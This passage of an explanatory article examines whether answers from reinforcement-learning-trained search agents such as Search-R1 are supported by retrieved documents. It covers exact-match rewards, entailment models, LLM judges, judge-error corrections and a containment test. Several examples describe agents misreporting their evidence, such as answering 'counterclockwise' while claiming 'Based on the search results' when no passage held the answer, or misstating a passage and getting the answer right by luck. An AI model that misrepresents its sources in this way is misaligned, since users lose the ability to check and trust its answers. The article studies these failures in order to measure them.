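# Whether the answers of search agents trained by reinforcement learning are supported by the documents they retrieve

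## What does it mean for a search agent's answer to be supported?

A search agent is a language model that answers questions using a search engine. It writes a query, reads the documents the search engine returns, and then either writes another query or gives an answer. Since 2025 researchers have trained many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. The usual reward for a search agent is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on how the agent arrived at it.

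Documents support a statement if a reader who trusted them would have to accept it as true. Researchers also call this grounding, attribution or faithfulness. An answer can be correct without being supported, because a language model can sometimes answer from what it learned in training, even if the documents it retrieved are useless or it retrieved none.

### The search loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that much later work starts from. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), which compares training methods, calls it "the most widely adopted outcome-reward baseline". The model receives a question with short instructions to reason first whenever new information arrives, call the search engine if it lacks some knowledge, search as often as necessary, and give the final answer without explanation. Opening and closing tags separate the reasoning,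 search queries, retrieved documents and answer. The model writes everything except the retrieved documents, which the program running it inserts.

An attempt then goes as follows:

1. The model generates text until it closes a query block or an answer block.
2. If it has closed a query block, the program sends the query to the search engine and pastes the top three passages into the text. The model continues from there, with everything so far still in view.
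3. If it has closed an answer block, the attempt ends.
4. If it has done neither, the program inserts a line telling the model that its action was not correct, and the model tries again.

The loop also stops when the model reaches its action limit, which is four by default. The record of one attempt, with its reasoning, queries, documents and answer, is called a trajectory, or a rollout in many papers.

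The search engine in this recipe searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia rather than the live web. It uses a retriever called E5, a model that turns queries and passages into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. Because the corpus is fixed, researchers can repeat experiments and check exactly which passages the agent was given.

The reward is exact match. If $\hat a$ is the agent's answer, $a$ a reference answer and $N$ a function that lower-cases text and strips punctuation, articles and extra spaces, then

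$$r = 1 \text{ if } N(\hat a) = N(a) \text{ for some accepted } a, \text{ and } r = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

"Exact match" is also the name of the test score for a set of questions, which is the share of the model's answers that earn a 1.

A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model towards the trajectories that earned the reward. These trajectories also contain retrieved Wikipedia passages, which the agent does not need to learn to write. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved text, so that only the tokens (words or pieces of words) the model generated enter the training loss. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.431 exact match over seven question sets when trained with the mask, and 0.343 without it. With the mask, passages influence training only through what the model writes after reading them. No term in the reward or the loss compares the answer with the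 passages to check whether they support it.

In one trajectory that Jin and colleagues print, the loop works as intended. The question asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume named Curious. A query about the perfume returned a passage naming Britney Spears, and a query about her returned a passage giving her birthplace as McComb, Mississippi. The model ran one more search, on McComb, and then answered correctly. A second model, trained with the same kind of reward but no search engine, answered Houston because it had reasoned that the singer was Beyoncé. Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as the model verifying its conclusion. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead treats any search after the one that first returned the answer as potentially redundant, and reduces the credit it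 receives in training.

### Parametric memory and the question sets

Parametric memory is the knowledge stored in a model's parameters during training, which it can recall without looking anything up. The simplest way to estimate it is to ask the model the questions with search switched off. The table below gives the results for the seven question sets that Jin and colleagues used to test their agents and that most later studies reuse. The scores are exact match for 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. The "no search" column is for the instruction-tuned version answering directly, and the last column is for the base version after Search-R1 training.

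| Question set | What it asks | No search | After training with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | Real queries from Google users, such as the colour of the cue ball in pool | 0.134 | 0.480 |
| TriviaQA | Questions by trivia and quiz writers | 0.408 | 0.638 |
| PopQA | One fact about one entity, often an obscure one, such as the author of *A Theft* | 0.140 | 0.457 |
| HotpotQA | Crowd-written questions that draw on two Wikipedia articles | 0.183 | 0.433 |
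| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Template-built questions that chain or compare facts from several articles | 0.250 | 0.382 |
| MuSiQue | Chains of two to four simple questions, such as which castle stands in the birthplace of an album's performer | 0.031 | 0.196 |
| Bamboogle | 125 hand-written questions that each combine two facts | 0.120 | 0.432 |

The last four are sets of multi-hop questions, which need facts from two or more documents. Training uses about 170,000 questions, all from NQ and HotpotQA, so the other five sets test whether the learned behaviour carries over. Bamboogle is so small that a single question moves its score by 0.8 percentage points, so striking results on it deserve caution.

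Models can answer many of the questions in some of these sets from memory, but almost none in others. On TriviaQA, the direct-answer score is 0.288 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.408 for the 7-billion version and 0.531 for the 14-billion version, all of them small models by 2026 standards. A larger model can therefore be right more often without relying on its documents.

The models do better from memory on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on NQ, even though 2WikiMultiHopQA is a multi-hop set. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma et al., 2026) reports the same pattern for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which answered 21.2% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly without search, against 14.2% for NQ and 2.9% for MuSiQue. The likely reason is that about 46% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions involve a comparison, and a guesser has even odds on a question such as which of two films came out first. A correct answer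 without documents therefore need not reflect knowledge. What a model can recall also depends on how one elicits it. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.408 on TriviaQA when it answered directly, while a model of the same size reached 0.539 after reinforcement learning with no search engine. Simply asking the untrained model therefore understates what a trained agent might produce from memory.

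### Four trajectories, one correct answer

An invented example helps distinguish the ways an answer can relate to the retrieved documents. The question "What is the birthplace of the architect of the Sydney Opera House?" takes two hops, from the building to its architect, Jørn Utzon, and from Utzon to his birthplace, Copenhagen. Four trajectories start with the same query about the opera house, which returns a passage naming Utzon, a Danish architect, as the building's designer. Each then makes a second query, about Utzon, and answers "Copenhagen".

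In the straightforward case, which we call *shown*, the second search returns a passage saying that Utzon was born in Copenhagen and grew up in Aalborg. The model repeats the birthplace in its reasoning and answers Copenhagen. If the passages had been blank, it would have guessed Aarhus.

In the trajectory *missing*, the second search returns passages about Utzon's other buildings and his prizes, but none of them gives his birthplace. The model writes in its reasoning that the birthplace is missing, then adds from parametric memory that Utzon came from Copenhagen, and its answer is correct.

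*Misstated* has the same passages as *shown*, but the model reasons that Utzon grew up in Copenhagen and so must have been born there. According to the passage, he grew up in Aalborg, and the inference would be poor even if he had grown up in Copenhagen. The answer is correct by luck. This model, too, would have guessed Aarhus if the passages had been blank.

*Already known* has the same queries, passages, reasoning and answer as *shown*, word for word, but a different model produced it. This model has Utzon's birthplace in parametric memory and would have answered "Copenhagen" whatever the search had returned.

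We can ask three separate questions about a search agent's trajectory. The first, presence, is whether the retrieved documents contain the answer. The second, accurate reporting, is whether the agent's reasoning represents those documents correctly. The third, evidence dependence, is whether the answer would change if the documents were removed or altered.

| Trajectory | Presence | Accurate reporting | Evidence dependence | Exact match |
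|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shown* | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| *Missing* | no | yes | no | 1 |
| *Misstated* | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| *Already known* | yes | yes | no | 1 |

Presence, accurate reporting and evidence dependence cannot substitute for one another. *Missing* and *already known* differ only in presence, *shown* and *misstated* only in accurate reporting, and *shown* and *already known* only in evidence dependence. A careful reader can check presence and accurate reporting from the trajectory, because both are properties of the record. Evidence dependence is a property of the model, so distinguishing *shown* from *already known* requires an experiment in which the model answers again with different documents.

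Exact match gives all four trajectories a score of 1. Cheng and colleagues criticize correctness rewards in general for giving equal credit to an answer based on evidence, an answer given directly from memory, and an answer recalled from memory after an unnecessary search.

Real trajectories are usually messier than these. Liu and colleagues give one for the NQ question of which way the earth orbits the sun. The passages covered the length of the orbit, its eccentricity and the dates of perihelion and the equinox, but not its direction. The agent answered "counterclockwise", which matches the reference, and introduced the answer with "Based on the search results", so this trajectory fails on both presence and accurate reporting. In *missing*, the agent at least acknowledges in its reasoning that the information is missing.

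Presence is hard to judge because the answer's words may appear in a passage that does not support it. Utzon studied architecture in Copenhagen, and a passage that mentioned only this would contain the word "Copenhagen" without showing where he was born. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own check, which looks for the text of the reference answer in the retrieved passages. Deciding whether a passage supports a statement is a large enough problem to need separate treatment. Multi-hop questions also allow partial presence. If the model had already known that Utzon designed the opera house and searched for him directly, the passages might show his birthplace without connecting him to the building. When Cheng and colleagues had human annotators judge correct answers, they included a middle grade, "partially supported", for evidence that covers only some of the hops.

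The table applies a narrow reading of accurate reporting, on which reasoning fails only if it misrepresents what the passages contain. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which takes Search-R1 as its standard example, applies a wider one, asking whether the reasoning that follows a set of passages ignores them, contradicts them or makes claims they do not support. Under this wider test *missing* would probably fail as well, because its reasoning introduces Copenhagen, which appears in none of the documents. The choice of test affects comparisons between studies, since a model that openly supplements its documents from memory passes only the narrow one.

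Misreporting can also lead to a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues show an agent answering the cue-ball question in NQ. Its passages mention white cue balls and the red object balls of kaisa, a Finnish game, but the agent took red to be the cue ball's colour and answered "red". Exact match gave this trajectory a 0. An outcome reward therefore penalises misreporting that makes the answer wrong, but does not penalise cases like *misstated*, where the answer is still correct.

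### Supported and true

Whether an answer is supported depends on the documents, not on the facts, so an answer can be true but unsupported, or supported but false. The orbit answer was true but unsupported. If an agent were asked for the current British prime minister and searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the passages would name Theresa May. That answer would be fully supported, but it has been false since July 2019. Errors in the documents have the same effect. If the passage on Utzon had wrongly given Aalborg as his birthplace, "Aalborg" would have been the supported answer.

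A subtler failure occurs when the documents support a statement that does not answer the question. One PopQA question in Liu and colleagues' paper asks for the screenwriter of *Abandoned*. The agent found a passage on a 2010 Bosnian film, *The Abandoned*, and correctly identified its writer as Zlatko Topčić. The passage supports that statement, but the exact match score is 0 because the reference answer is Elizabeth Sarnoff, who wrote a different work. The question does not indicate which *Abandoned* it means, so the reference answer is an imperfect proxy for the truth.

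Support matters even when an answer is correct, because users don't have the reference answer that is available in training and testing. At best, they know how often the agent is right on average, which doesn't tell them which answers to trust. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model had an exact match score of 0.431, so it failed to match the reference on more than half of the test questions. (Exact match counts some correct answers in other wording as failures, but too few to change the conclusion that the model is often wrong.) A supporting passage helps users decide whether to trust a particular answer, because they can read two sentences about Utzon and judge whether the source is reliable. Without support, they have to redo the research to check the answer. Zhou and colleagues make a related point about the reasoning, which lets users follow how the agent broke a complex question into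 simpler searches and got from there to its answer. This benefit disappears if the reasoning misstates the documents.

One can reasonably argue against requiring support for every answer, because searching takes time and computation, and a model that reliably knows the capital of France gains nothing from looking it up. Cheng and colleagues want agents to search only when they need to, and their reward gives extra credit for correct answers without searching when the model's own knowledge is probably enough. This makes sense if the goal is accuracy, but it is less useful to a user who has to verify the answer, because that user cannot tell a reliable memory from a lucky guess. Whether accuracy or verifiability matters more depends on how serious a mistake would be.

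Such a user has little reason to care about the difference between *shown* and *already known*, since both come with a passage to check. Evidence dependence matters when the documents change. Suppose an editor corrected the passage because new records placed Utzon's birth in another town. The model behind *shown* would give the new answer, but the one behind *already known* would retrieve the corrected passage and might well still answer "Copenhagen".

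## How is it decided whether a document supports a statement?

To check whether the retrieved documents contain an answer, or whether an agent's reasoning reports them correctly, one must judge whether a text supports a statement. Trained people set the standard for these judgments, but they are too slow for reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) found that practised annotators needed about 73 seconds per answer in a question-answering task. At that speed, one person would need about 3,450 hours to judge a single answer to each of the 170,000 questions in Search-R1's training set. Researchers therefore use programs, and mistakes by these programs affect every rate of support the researchers report.

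### The human standard

Rashkin and colleagues call a statement $s$ "attributable to identified sources" $P$ if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to $P$, $s$". Suppose a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes this test because a reader can work out his age from the dates, even though the passage doesn't state it.

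The test works only on a statement that makes sense on its own. We can't judge whether a document supports "25 years old" without knowing whose age it is and at what date. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to the explicature, a full sentence that states what the original means in context. Search agents usually answer in fragments, so their answers must be expanded this way first. In the Sydney Opera House example, the explicature of "Copenhagen" is "The architect of the Sydney Opera House was born in Copenhagen".

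Annotators first see the answer and any conversation before it, but not the source, and say whether they can understand everything in the answer. Hiding the source stops them from using it to fill the gaps in a vague answer. They then read the source and say whether all the information in the answer is "fully supported by the source document", so one unsupported detail fails the whole answer. Five annotators judge each answer and the majority decides. The annotators do not judge whether the source is reliable.

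To check the ratings, Rashkin and colleagues had small language models answer questions in a conversation, some with the relevant document and some without it. Among the understandable answers from fine-tuned models, annotators rated 87% to 88% as attributable to the document when the model had seen it, and 22% to 25% when it had not. The gap suggests that the ratings measure something real. But roughly 15% of all the answers written without the document, including those that were not understandable, were still rated attributable to it, so even a careful human rating cannot establish that an answer depended on the document.

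### Agreement and kappa

Two people who judge the same answers will agree on some of them by luck. If each passes 95% of answers at random, they agree about 90.5% of the time without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the share of cases on which two raters agree, and let $a$ and $b$ be the shares that each of them passes. If they decided independently, they would agree on a share $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Kappa is then

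$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two raters.

Pairs of annotators in the study by Rashkin and colleagues agreed on the support question 88% to 92% of the time, with an alpha between 0.69 and 0.79 on four datasets. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, also rated 50 examples from each of two datasets. The annotators agreed with these experts less than with each other, with an alpha of 0.54 on conversational questions, and tended to be more lenient. In one dispute, the question was about a charity that John Mayer works for, and the document described a charity founded by "mayer", with no first name. The annotators accepted the answer and the experts did not. Both readings are defensible, so a program that disagrees with the human label in such a case has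 not clearly made an error.

### Entailment models

An entailment model is a classifier that predicts whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. To check support, one enters the document as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. *TRUE* (2022), which put human-labelled datasets from several tasks into one format, found that large entailment models did well across them. Training data matters, especially for small models. In *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024), training on a synthetic dataset instead of a standard one improved the average score on the TRUE datasets by 8.6% for the smallest model and 3.0% for the largest.

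Zhou and colleagues check search agents with Google's T5-XXL TRUE mixture, an entailment model. In one check, they test whether the agent's last block of reasoning, rather than a retrieved document, supports its final answer. They compare the entailment model with a substring match, which passes an answer if its text appears in the reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model on NQ, the substring match passed 80.8% of answers and the entailment model passed 58.3%. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of answers, with a kappa of 0.456.

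Those figures imply that in about 23% of cases the answer appeared in the reasoning but the entailment model rejected it, while the reverse happened in about 1%. Zhou and colleagues found that many of the rejected cases were coherent. They attribute the rejections to the short answers, since the entailment model was trained on more symmetrical pairs than a paragraph and a two-word answer. Rewriting each answer as a full statement of what it means in context would be a natural fix, but they chose the substring match instead.

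The substring match has its own faults. Like any search for an answer's words, it can pass an unsupported "Copenhagen", and it also rejects a correct answer in different words. The two methods do not even differ consistently from agent to agent. For the 3-billion-parameter version of DeSA, another search agent, the entailment model passed 72.6% of the NQ answers and the substring match only 45.2%. They agreed on 46.4%, which is slightly worse than chance. (The containment test, which looks for the reference answer in the retrieved documents, is a substring match too.)

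Readers can check a printed kappa by recomputing it from the published rates. For Search-R1's answers on NQ, pass rates of 80.8% and 58.3% give a chance agreement of 55.1%. With the observed agreement of 75.6%, kappa is 0.456, which matches the printed value. The recomputed and printed values differ for the test of whether each search query follows from the reasoning before it. An LLM judge passed 93.5% of Search-R1's queries on NQ, the entailment model passed 95.1%, and they agreed on 94.7%. Chance agreement would be about 89.2%, so kappa should be about 0.51, but the peer-reviewed version of the paper still gives 0.058.

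Zhou and colleagues attribute their low kappas to having very few failing cases. That does lower kappa, but the formula already accounts for it, and with these pass rates a kappa of 0.058 would require agreement of about 0.90. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different sets of queries. The same column has similar mismatches for other agents, though the figures for the 7-billion-parameter DeSA on NQ are consistent. The researchers rely on the high agreement when they adopt the entailment model as their automatic check on queries. A kappa of 0.51 would give that choice moderate support, while 0.058 would give it almost none.

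### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that receives the document, the statement and written instructions, and returns a verdict. It can handle fragments and apply criteria other than strict entailment, but what it measures depends on the wording of the instructions. Zhou and colleagues use an LLM judge for their wider test of accurate reporting. Reasoning that contradicts the documents should fail this test, but the prompt asks only whether the model "considers the retrieved information". Under a literal reading, the *misstated* trajectory would pass, because the agent did read the passage on Utzon, even though it got it wrong.

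*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that such verifiers make different errors on different kinds of claims. On general-domain claims, the most common error was lexical overlap bias, in which shared wording misleads the verifier. It occurred in 5.3% of all examples. The next most common was failing to combine several pieces of evidence, at 4.6%. On scientific claims, the verifier was mostly too strict, and 41.4% of its errors came from rejecting claims because the document did not state every component explicitly.

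A document can overlap with a statement without supporting it. In a test case from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum of terms used to approximate functions, and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. The page covers the right topic, and the claim would be supported if it said "infinite" instead of "finite", so a judge has to notice that one word.

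Average scores can conceal this kind of error. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compares ratings by people and by GPT-5.4 of how well a student policy chatbot's answers were grounded in the retrieved text, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages were almost equal, at 1.632 for people and 1.667 for GPT-5.4, but kappa was only 0.400. The model often rated individual answers too high or too low, and the errors cancelled out. Such a judge may be good enough for estimating an average, but it is much less useful for providing a reward, because training rewards or penalises each trajectory separately.

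Adding more judges is a common remedy. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* uses the verdicts of six LLM judges as the reference labels for 624 pairs of claims and citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues against relying on such panels, because averaging judges with different thresholds gives no ground truth to measure them against. This objection is strongest when the judges share a weakness, since voting cannot remove an error that most of them make. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, labelled 160 examples from four datasets. Their labels were a reasonable proxy for human ones only on the easiest dataset, which consists of short factual answers. Most answers from search agents resemble the answers in that dataset, but the agents' reasoning does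 not.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a test in which GPT, Grok and Gemini models judged answers after the researchers had altered some of the passages. When a judge flagged a wrong claim, the source it cited was one of the altered passages in 94% to 98.5% of cases. This is evidence that the flags are usually correct, but it doesn't show that the judges catch most errors.

### Scoring claim by claim

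A long answer can be partly supported. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, score this with two prompts to a language model. The model first breaks the answer into short statements, and then decides for each one whether the retrieved documents support it. If $S$ is the set of statements and $V$ the subset that the documents support, the faithfulness score is

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}.$$

Take the *missing* trajectory, whose passages name Utzon as the Danish architect of the opera house but do not give his birthplace. Suppose that the agent had answered with a full sentence: "Jørn Utzon, a Danish architect born in Copenhagen, designed the Sydney Opera House." The model might extract three statements:

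1. Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House (supported).
2. Utzon was a Danish architect (supported).
3. Utzon was born in Copenhagen (not supported).

The score is 2/3. If the model splits the second statement into "Utzon was Danish" and "Utzon was an architect", the score rises to 3/4, although the answer has not changed. If the agent had answered just "Copenhagen", the score would be 0. Extra supported statements therefore raise the score even when the only unsupported statement is the one the user asked about. All these answers fail under the rule used by Rashkin and colleagues.

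Es and colleagues tested Ragas on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages on recent events. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it. Two annotators, who agreed in about 95% of cases, picked the more faithful answer in each pair. Ragas's ranking matched theirs in 95% of the pairs, compared with 72% when ChatGPT scored each answer directly from 0 to 10. The answers were fairly easy to tell apart because the events took place after ChatGPT's training data ended. The test also measured only how well Ragas ranks two answers, not how reliable its verdicts on single statements are.

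Splitting can also produce statements that nobody can judge. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected examples from 14 support-checking benchmarks and asked a language model whether each statement was verifiable when read alone. They removed about 42% of the examples at this stage, including "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't make clear what "this" is. A splitting step that copies pronouns without replacing them creates the same problem.

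### Small models that imitate a judge

Reinforcement learning requires a verdict on every trajectory, and calling a large judge model each time is slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues therefore used distillation, training a smaller model to reproduce the large model's verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled whether the reasoning considered the documents in 27,000 examples from Search-R1's trajectories on NQ and HotpotQA. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 24,000 of these examples and tested it on the other 3,000, 100 of which one researcher also labelled by hand. The table gives agreement, with kappa in brackets.

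| Scorer | Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3,000 examples | Against one researcher, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.753 (0.506) | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 0.899 (0.797) | 0.910 (0.819) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.920 (0.840) | 0.850 (0.699) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.915 (0.829) | 0.870 (0.739) |

In the first column, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is its agreement with itself on a second run. Its judgments differed between runs on 8% of examples, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable, so the distilled model's 0.899 is close to the best that could be expected.

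In the second column, the distilled model outperforms the judge whose labels it was trained on. The difference could be real, because training on thousands of labels can average out a judge's random errors. But it is only six examples out of 100, and the 95% intervals overlap, at about 84 to 95 for the distilled model's 91 correct verdicts and about 77 to 91 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 85. The only annotator was also an author, and we cannot tell how often a second person would have agreed with the labels.

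A distilled model may also do worse on behaviour it rarely saw in training. On NQ, the distilled model agreed with Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 88.0% of cases from the standard Search-R1 model. Agreement fell to 73.2%, with a kappa of 0.384, for a variant of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for correct formatting. The distilled model passed 33.9% of that variant's cases, while Claude passed 24.1%. The variant often moves straight from the documents to the next query without discussing them. This is a concern if a distilled scorer provides the reward, because training can move the agent's behaviour away from the examples the scorer learned from.

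### Testing the checkers

The main public test of support checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of documents and claims with human labels and has 29,320 claims in its test split. Its metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so a checker that passes everything scores 50%.

In November 2026 the best published score was 79.45%, by the model nimble-v4-max. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.51% for a system that breaks a claim into parts and has several models check each part. The 95% interval for that score is 78.5% to 80.5%, so the two scores are too close to show which system is better. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they ran the frozen system on the test split only once and released its predictions.

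Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can differ in how many unsupported claims they catch. GauntletScore passed 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson also tested one of the commercial models inside it, which they call Reader A, by asking it a single question about each whole claim. Reader A passed 89.1% of supported claims and caught 66.6% of unsupported ones, yet its balanced accuracy was less than two points lower than GauntletScore's. On ClaimVerify, the dataset drawn from answers by generative search engines, Reader A caught only 55.2% of unsupported claims.

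Reading a claim in parts can catch more unsupported claims, but it can also reject more supported ones. On long news articles with summaries of several sentences, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and Reader A caught 21, and many of the gains came from isolating one wrong detail. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore passed 71% of the supported claims, while Reader A passed 88%. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents read a sample of the WiCE errors, but no person checked the agents' reading. The agents attributed GauntletScore's own misses mostly to strictness, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase.

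GauntletScore was also less accurate on longer documents, scoring 81.0% on those under 200 words and 77.4% on those of 800 words or more. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found that five other checkers were biased against heavily paraphrased statements and against statements that draw on distant parts of a document. Search agents usually read a few short passages, which should make their answers easier to check, but their multi-hop questions should make checking harder. Seo and colleagues found that a small fine-tuned checker, MiniCheck 7B, fell well behind larger models on examples that combine several facts.

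Some apparent model errors are due to mislabeled or ambiguous benchmark examples. Seo and colleagues ran four language models on 1,749 examples, used LLM judges to select 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning looked sound, and had two people review each one. They concluded that 117 examples had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous, together about 16% of the 1,749. In one ambiguous case, the document called a football team "United" and the statement called it the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United, so whether the document supports the statement depends on what the reader knows.

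After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro F1, which weights the supported and unsupported classes equally, rose from 76.0 to 86.0, and MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine checkers. The cleaning probably favours language models somewhat, because only labels that conflicted with such models' outputs were reviewed. A wrong label that matched the outputs of all four models would have stayed in. Still, the benchmark scores probably understate how good the checkers are, and small differences between scores are weak evidence of which checker is better.

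### Correcting for judge error

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate of how often agents are supported, because the effect of its errors is predictable. Let $\theta$ be the true share of supported cases, $q_1$ the share of supported cases the judge passes, and $q_0$ the share of unsupported cases it catches. The measured pass rate $p$ combines correct passes with mistaken ones:

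$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta).$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for $\theta$, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Zhou and colleagues' judge passed 0.685 of the reasoning it checked for Search-R1 on NQ. If the judge passes 90% of supported cases and 10% of unsupported ones, the true supported rate is $(0.685 - 0.1)/0.8$, or about 0.73. The table gives the true rate under these error rates and under those of real checkers on LLM-AggreFact.

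| Checker whose error rates are assumed | Supported cases passed | Unsupported cases passed | True rate if the measured rate is 0.685 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative judge | 90% | 10% | 0.73 |
| GauntletScore, average | 81.9% | 22.8% | 0.77 |
| Reader A, average | 89.1% | 33.4% | 0.63 |
| Reader A, on ClaimVerify | 91.9% | 44.8% | 0.50 |

None of these is the judge that produced the 0.685, and Zhou and colleagues do not report that judge's two error rates. Their 100 hand-labelled examples narrow the range only a little. Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with the human labels on 87 of them, and its kappa implies that about half of the examples were supported. If all 13 errors were mistaken passes, the true rate behind 0.685 would be about 0.57. If all were mistaken rejections, it would be about 0.93. An agreement figure alone is not enough to correct a score, because it does not show which way the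 judge errs.

Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's two error rates from a sample labelled by both people and the judge, and include the uncertainty of that sample in the final interval. With 50 supported and 50 unsupported examples, and a judge that is right on 90% of each, their formula gives an interval of at least about 0.08 on either side of 0.73, however many test questions there are. The correction still works if the labelled sample has a different share of supported cases from the test set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

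The judge's errors also affect comparisons between agents. If its error rates are the same for both agents, the measured gap between them is smaller than the true gap, but their order stays the same. With the illustrative judge, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. If the error rates differ between agents, the order can change. Suppose that 73% of each agent's cases are supported, and the judge passes 90% of the supported cases for both agents, but passes 10% of the unsupported cases for one and 30% for the other. Their measured rates would be 68% and 74%.

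*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to justify applying one set of judge error rates to several models. The distilled scorer agreed less with Claude on the formatting variant of Search-R1, which suggests that the concern applies to search agents. Zhou and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' work on calibration but report uncorrected rates, so a difference of a few points between two of their agents could come from the judge's errors.

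## How often is a correct answer missing from the documents the agent retrieved?

The containment test checks whether the text of the reference answer appears in the retrieved documents, so it needs no model. Liu and colleagues ran it on agents before and after outcome training, using the same seven question sets as Jin and colleagues.

### The containment test and the four types of trajectory

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of accepted reference answers to a question and $o_k$ the text that the agent's $k$-th search returned. The test result is

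$$H = 1 \text{ if } \mathrm{lower}(a) \text{ occurs in } \mathrm{lower}(o_k) \text{ for some } a \in \mathcal{A} \text{ and some } k, \text{ and } H = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here "lower" means converting to lower case, so the test ignores capitalization. It runs on the text the agent saw, which the program cuts off after 1,024 tokens. Liu and colleagues call a trajectory with $H = 1$ a hit, and one matching passage anywhere in the trajectory is enough. Trajectories fall into four types, depending on whether they are hits and whether the final answer is correct.

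| Type | Answer text found? | Final answer right? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, supported | yes | yes | The agent found a passage naming Saul Bellow as the author of *A Theft* and answered "Saul Bellow" |
| B, hit but wrong | yes | no | The passages mentioned white cue balls, and the agent answered "red" |
| C, missed and wrong | no | no | The agent named the writer of the wrong film called *Abandoned* |
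| D, unsupported but correct | no | yes | The agent answered "counterclockwise" when no passage gave the direction of the earth's orbit |

Type B also includes trajectories in which the agent found the answer text but ran out of turns before answering.

Of the four invented trajectories about the Sydney Opera House, *shown*, *misstated* and *already known* are type A. *Missing* is type D, provided none of its passages mentions Copenhagen for some other reason. The containment test therefore cannot measure accurate reporting or evidence dependence, and an agent that never uses its documents could still score high on it.

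### From hits to the supported share

Liu and colleagues compute four rates over a set of questions. They count an answer as correct here if it contains a reference answer, which is more lenient than exact match. Writing $\tilde{C} = 1$ for such an answer, the rates are

$$\text{hit rate} = P(H = 1), \qquad \text{accuracy given a hit} = P(\tilde{C} = 1 \mid H = 1),$$

$$\text{supported correctness} = \text{hit rate} \times \text{accuracy given a hit}, \qquad \text{supported share} = \frac{\text{supported correctness}}{P(\tilde{C} = 1)}.$$

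Supported correctness is the fraction of all questions that the agent answers correctly after a hit. The supported share is the fraction of its correct answers that come after a hit. One minus the supported share is therefore the fraction of correct answers that are missing from the documents the agent retrieved.

After outcome training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent retrieved passages containing the correct answer for 24 of Bamboogle's 125 questions, a hit rate of 19.2%. It answered 15 of those 24 correctly (62.5%), so its supported correctness was 15/125, or 12.0%. It answered 35 questions correctly in total, so the supported share was 15/35, or 42.9%. The other 20 correct answers appeared in none of the retrieved passages.

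Over all seven sets, the same agent had an average hit rate of 45.79% and an average accuracy given a hit of 65.98%, which multiply to 30.21%. The figures for the separate sets imply an average lenient accuracy of about 39.3%. Dividing 30.21 by 39.3 gives 76.9%, the supported share that Liu and colleagues report. By this measure, about 23% of correct answers were not supported by the retrieved documents.

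### Before and after outcome training

To see what training changed, Liu and colleagues also tested two models before training, with the same search tool and instructions. These were the 3-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer model with 30 billion parameters. Each cell below gives the percentage before and then after training with the Search-R1 recipe.

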